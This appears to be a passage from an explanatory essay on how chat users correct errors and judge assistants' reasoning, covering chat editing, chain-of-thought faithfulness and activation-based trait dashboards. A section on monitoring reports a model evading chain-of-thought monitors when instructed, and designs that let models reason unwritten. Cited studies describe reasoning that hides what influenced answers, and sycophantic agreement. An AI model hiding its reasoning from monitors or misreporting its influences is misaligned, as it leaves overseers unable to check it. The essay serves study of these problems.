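Restarting took an average of 42 additional turns in these games, compared with 8 for Loci, because the assistant had to gather all the information again and could repeat its mistakes. The gap was much smaller when the assistant had to collect requirements such as a hotel's area and price. Restarting then took 3.2 turns and Loci 2.6, probably because the assistant could recover each lost detail with one direct question. A person can avoid most of these extra turns by opening the new chat with a complete request.

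Recovery took 41% fewer turns on average with Loci's ranking than when Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own earlier updates by how likely they were to need repair. Current assistants are far stronger than Llama 3.1 8B and may be better at diagnosing their own errors.

Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want, which exists for hotels or tables of statistics but not for essays. It also relies on the user's goal staying the same, and its tests were based on the assumption that users always confirm or reject a detail correctly. Loci is designed to find places where the assistant misread the user, whereas in the original GDP example the user typed the wrong year. Asking "Do you want figures for 2021?" could expose either kind of mistake.

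### Asking before the mistake spreads

An assistant could ask such questions earlier, before it has built anything on a doubtful detail. In *Know Your Mistakes*, Dey, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave language models an extra component that predicts which details of a request, such as a hotel's location, the user has mentioned. These predictions help find likely errors in the assistant's record of the request. The assistant can then correct the record itself or ask the user to confirm it in a "friction turn".

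Self-correction raised the share of fully correct records from 67.13% to 70.51%, and user confirmations brought a similar gain. Dey and colleagues suggest that confirmations could also stop people from relying too much on an assistant. Higher accuracy on existing dialogues can't show that they would, because busy users may answer "yes" without reading the question.

An assistant that asks for confirmation only when it is uncertain would also miss some mistakes. It would have reason to ask about "Iceland's latest GDP", which could refer to more than one year. But if a user asks "What was Iceland's GDP in 2021?" and meant a different year, the question is still clear, and the assistant would probably just answer it. Repeating the year in the answer would still give the user another chance to spot the slip.

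### Can saved versions provide both a clean context and a full record?

Removing a mistake can help the model but mislead people who read the conversation later. Suppose the user copies the 2021 figure into a report and then edits the question. A colleague who opens the chat to check the report finds a question about 2022 and a different figure, with no sign that the assistant ever gave the one in the report. A rewritten transcript would even contain replies the assistant never gave in the original conversation. Barry and Hines accept that this complicates accountability, and consider rewriting unsuitable where people need a permanent record, as in legal work.

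Saved versions seem to solve the problem, because the application can store every version and send the model only the current one. Some products already do this. Scholarly, a smaller chat product, keeps both replies after a retry and sends the model only the selected one, according to its *Retrying with a Different Model*. When a user edits a message in Opal, the messages that followed it stay on the earlier branch, and the user can switch between versions with arrows. GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* (2025) describes a similar history of edits in an assistant for programmers. Participants in Barry and Hines's study also asked for a version history and a display of what had changed.

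But a stored version is useful only if people can open it. In *Urgent regression* (August 21, 2026), a ChatGPT user reported that the arrows for switching between versions sometimes disappeared when the page reloaded. In another forum thread, *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour*, a user named Andy said he could see a counter reading "6/6" but couldn't open the other five versions. He had recently copied part of a message into an email draft before editing it, because he wasn't sure he could get the original back. Another user in the thread said that ChatGPT's data export should still contain every version, in a file format meant for software. These users' accounts don't establish what caused the problem or how many people it affected.

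Readers also need to know that other versions exist. The colleague checking the report would have no reason to look for an older question unless the application marked the edited message. A shared copy of the chat would need the same mark. To explain a particular answer, the application would have to record which version the model had received.

Keeping everything reduces privacy. Someone who edits a message to remove a password or a medical detail wants that information deleted, not stored in an earlier version. An organization can reduce this conflict by keeping its own record. For example, employees can hide a locked chat from their regular history in ChatGPT, but it stays in the logs available to their employer, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes*. This preserves the organization's record but doesn't keep the chat private from the employer.

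Editing, branching or restarting a chat doesn't undo what the assistant has already done outside it. If the assistant has emailed the 2021 figure to a client and the user then edits the original question, the client still has the email, but it is no longer in the model's context. A follow-up message in the same chat is better in that case, because the assistant needs to know about the first email to write a correction.

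## Does the conversation show how the model reached its answer?

Even a user who has every version of a chat and every input to it may not be able to tell what caused an answer. The cause matters because it helps the user decide which other answers to doubt. If the assistant gave the wrong closing day for the Louvre because it confused the museum with the Musée d'Orsay, its other statements about the Louvre are suspect, but if it guessed the day, every opening time in the itinerary is suspect.

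### "Why did you say that?"

The easiest way to look for the cause of an error is to ask the assistant. Suppose the tourist asks, "Why did you say Mondays?" and the assistant replies, "Sorry, I was thinking of the Musée d'Orsay." The model writes this reply from the conversation so far, which contains the words of its earlier answer but not the computation that produced them, so it could have given the same apology even if a developer had written the false answer.

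Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) write in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* that language models are "highly unreliable" at describing how they arrived at their output, and that their explanations are often convincing but spurious. They base this claim on earlier research into models that are now several years old.

More recently, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how people judge such explanations. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, they showed participants exam answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Some participants saw that reasoning, while others saw an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterward. In 83% of cases, participants said V3's argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for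 R1's own reasoning. V3 had not produced the answers and could only guess how R1 had reached them, so an explanation can evidently seem helpful even when its writer doesn't know how the model got the answer.

The tourist can still use the assistant's explanation to decide what to check. If the Orsay does close on Mondays, the assistant may have confused the two museums, and its other details about the Louvre are worth checking.

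### Who can read the chain of thought?

Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can influence the answer, whereas an explanation written afterward can't.

Users of the main chat assistants generally don't see the full text of the model's reasoning. Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary, while DeepSeek R1 shows the original. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for finding errors in chains of thought, notes that products such as ChatGPT often hide the individual steps, so ordinary users have no established way to check them. Eight of the nine users surveyed for the paper said they reviewed a model's reasoning sometimes or often, but the researchers had chosen them for their experience.

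A summary can leave out the evidence a user needs. If the original read "The Orsay closes on Mondays, so the Louvre probably does too" and the summary read "Considered museum closing days", the tourist would not see the only sentence that explained the mistake.

### Tests of faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes it from validity, or whether the reasoning is sound. A chain can be valid without being faithful. For example, a model might take an answer from a hint in the user's message but write a correct derivation that never mentions the hint.

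Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer by asking a question twice and adding a hint the second time, such as "My friend thinks it's Monday." If the answer changes to Monday only when the hint is there, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) is a standard reference on reasoning that leaves out such influences. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites it for the finding that a model's written reasoning may not mention important influences on the answer.

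Another approach is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* argues that if the answer rarely changes, the chain is weak evidence about the underlying computation.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much individual steps in a model's reasoning affect its answer. The researchers stop a model partway through its reasoning, have it finish many times from that point, and count how often it reaches the right answer. If it succeeds in 40% of attempts from just before a sentence and 70% from just after it, that sentence has raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points. The researchers collected 1,800 responses to 180 questions from each model. When a model that reasoned before answering got the answer right, the most influential steps were usually calculations or steps that dealt with uncertainty. At least some of the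 text therefore affects the answer, but a reader can't tell which parts without such a test.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, researchers trained models on school mathematics problems with solutions they could verify step by step. A model trained only on valid solutions still gave invalid ones for 31.6% of its correct answers to the hardest problems. The researchers then trained models on solutions after shuffling a tenth of the tokens in some sentences. These models were almost as accurate, but none of their solutions passed verification.

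The paper's experiments show that a user who finds a mistake in a model's reasoning can't assume that the answer is wrong, and that a correct answer doesn't prove the reasoning was sound. The paper doesn't conclude that chains of thought are useless or unfaithful. A model may do useful computation internally while writing an invalid solution, and the experiments didn't test whether the text recorded that computation.

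### Newer models and monitoring

AI companies also use software to check chains of thought for unwanted behaviour. How well this works is called monitorability. In September 2026, OpenAI said the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI says preserving monitorability remains a core goal of its research.

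Fortune (2026) reported a related concern about Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly. This lets a model do more work without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further and eventually building models whose reasoning people couldn't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

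Monitoring software can read the full chain of thought and look for signs of a few kinds of misbehaviour, while a user with a summary wants to know whether a particular answer is right. Lower monitorability therefore doesn't show that Astra's summaries have become less useful for checking answers, but if a model wrote down less of its work, both the software and the user would have less to check.

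### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced later ones. They used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for easy mathematics problems. For each sentence they studied, they removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one.

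In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier one, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that earlier sentence, the model began to write something else. A reader might instead choose the earlier sentence that gave the distance, but removing it made no difference, perhaps because the problem also gave the distance.

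Participants chose the correct answer 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific background nor more time on a question helped. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants did better with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (37.8%) than with Qwen3's (20.9%), so the difficulty depends partly on the model.

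These results are a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as an explanation of what the model did. They are less relevant to finding errors, because a reader can see that "3 × 60 = 200" is wrong without knowing which earlier sentence led to it. Both models also solved every problem, so participants had no wrong answers to find.

### Does reading the reasoning help people find errors?

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) report the most favourable results in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They had GPT-5 solve mathematics, factual and logic problems in six formats, and inserted a single error into some of the solutions. Fifty people then looked for the errors. The table shows how often participants found the step with the error, how often they reported an error in a correct solution, and which format they preferred overall.

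| Format | Error located | False alarms | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| The most common result of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

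Plain reasoning did best on both measures of accuracy, but slightly more people preferred the format with a plan, where users missed over 40% of the errors. A company that chose a format based on what users preferred could therefore make errors harder to find.

The differences between formats are uncertain because the samples were small. With 50 participants who each judged one solution per format, 95.5% probably means 21 out of 22. The researchers also put errors into the factual problems in only two of the formats, so people weren't looking for the same errors in each. More importantly, the participants knew they were looking for errors, and every error was in the text they read. Someone planning a trip isn't told to look for errors, and the model's real mistake may not appear in what it wrote.

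Palod and colleagues used a harder and more realistic test, in which the answers themselves could be wrong. They recruited 125 high school graduates, 25 for each kind of explanation, and gave each of them eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, four with a correct AI answer and four with a wrong one. Participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong.

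| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In these figures, participants accepted right answers more often with the chain of thought than without it, and wrong answers equally often, so on balance it made their judgments slightly better. The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that chains of thought make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. The argument for the answer was the only explanation that increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. Each acceptance rate is based on roughly 100 judgments, so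 even the larger differences could partly be due to chance.

People who saw the full text still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so it was a poor safeguard. Participants were also less accurate when they found the text helpful. In those cases they accepted 87% of the answers, although only half of all the answers in the study were right, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgments were correct. Confusing reasoning may have served as a warning, much as contradictions did for the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues.

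People accepted the fewest errors when they saw arguments both for and against an answer. A user can ask an assistant for the strongest case against its answer, but neither argument necessarily describes how the model reached that answer.

### More reasoning and more agreement

Visible reasoning can also make people give too little weight to what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made decisions with advice from an AI. In one phase, they had a relevant fact about personality fit and knew that the AI didn't have it. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of decisions when they saw no reasoning and 81.7% when they saw a long version. A short version had nearly the same effect (81.3%), so the amount of detail alone doesn't explain the increase.

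People don't necessarily trust a model more when its reasoning is better, either. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people evaluated a model's reasoning about moral situations, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with its verdict than on whether its reasoning was sound. A tourist who already believes that the Louvre closes on Mondays may therefore trust a poor argument that it does.

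*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared model-written explanations with relevant passages from the source document in a task where people checked AI answers against that document. People relied on the AI more and trusted it more with explanations than with the document alone, but relied on it less with passages. Both aids could help people verify answers, but for lists and summaries people were somewhat less accurate with either one than with the document alone. Passages also tended to make people reject too many correct answers. For a single fact such as a closing day, the sentence on the museum's website is still more useful than the model's reasoning, because the tourist can compare it directly with the answer.

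Clearer presentation may help with long chains of thought, but the evidence is thin. *ReTrace* (2025) turned these chains into interactive diagrams, and one participant noticed a verification stage they had missed in the plain text. But people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the plain text, so the questions were too easy to show whether the diagrams improved accuracy.

### Displays of a model's internal activity

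Researchers can measure a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation, instead of relying on the text it produces. Chen and colleagues did this in 2024 for TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows how a chatbot appears to represent its user. They trained simple classifiers to estimate the user's age, gender, education and social class from the internal activity of a version of Meta's Llama 2. Users could see these estimates change during the chat and correct them.

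In one test, someone asked about transport to Hawaii, and the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its estimate of the user's social class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A user who received the second answer would see a false statement about flights in the transcript, but nothing about social class. Nineteen people tried the dashboard, and Chen and colleagues report that it helped them notice biased behaviour and feel more in control. Most had a background in science or technology, so other users might find it harder to interpret.

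*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) presents an interface that displays six of a chatbot's traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, roboticness and sophistication. A circular diagram shows the current level of each, and a chart below it shows how a selected trait has changed from turn to turn. When a message causes a large shift, the interface marks it in the chat.

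To measure a trait such as empathy, the researchers first had the model answer 40 questions under instructions to be empathetic and under instructions to be the opposite. They averaged its internal activity in each case and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, **v**, which represents the direction from unempathetic to empathetic. They then took the model's activity at the end of the user's latest message, **a**, and calculated

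*s* = (**a** · **v**) / |**v**|²

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in **a** by the matching number in **v** and adds the results. The bottom is the sum of the squares of the numbers in **v**. The score is how far the current activity extends in the direction of the trait, measured in lengths of **v**. In an invented example where **v** is (3, 4) and **a** is (2, 1), the score is (6 + 4) / (9 + 16) = 0.4. A negative score means the activity points toward the opposite trait. Karny and colleagues also rescaled the scores so that users could compare traits.

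The researchers tested the display with 246 people, who each had two ten-minute chats. Nobody saw a display in the first chat. In the second, 81 people again saw none, 85 saw a fixed diagram calculated from the system prompt, and 80 saw the full display, which changed after every message. Afterward, participants rated the chatbot on all six traits, and the researchers compared these ratings with the average scores during the chat.

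People with either display made smaller errors than people without one (*d* = −0.36), and people with the changing display made smaller errors than people with the fixed one (*d* = −0.32). The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary, and a negative value here means less error. Both improvements are modest. The changing display's advantage appeared only on the main measure, not when the researchers compared ratings with the scores at the start or end of the chat.

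Only people without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, and their accuracy did not justify the increase. The display helped most with a chatbot instructed to express opinions and play roles, whose behaviour varied more.

### What the scores can't settle

The display showed participants the same scores that the researchers used to grade their ratings. Karny and colleagues argue that people couldn't just copy the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation and not one moment in it. But someone who watched the empathy score stay below zero for ten minutes would have a large advantage over someone who had only read the replies. The experiment shows that people can learn the scores from the display, but it doesn't establish that the scores describe the chatbot better than its words do.

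One participant ignored the display, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. Its average score was −0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the study counted this as a large error. But the replies did read as supportive, so the participant was wrong only if the score captured something real that didn't show in the text. Karny and colleagues checked the scores against system prompts that called for different levels of each trait, and the two matched closely. This supports the scores in general but can't establish whether the score or the participant's rating was right about this conversation.

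The study also used just one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because the method requires access to a model's internal activity. Outsiders can't build the same display for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, although the companies that run them could.

None of the six traits is factual accuracy, so the display wouldn't have warned the tourist about the Louvre. Sycophancy is the trait most relevant to corrections, because a higher score after an objection could suggest that the assistant was about to agree just to please the user. But in the researchers' simulated chats with an ordinary assistant, messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised this score by an average of only 0.06, while messages designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66. The sycophancy score might therefore barely change when an assistant abandons a right answer under pressure.
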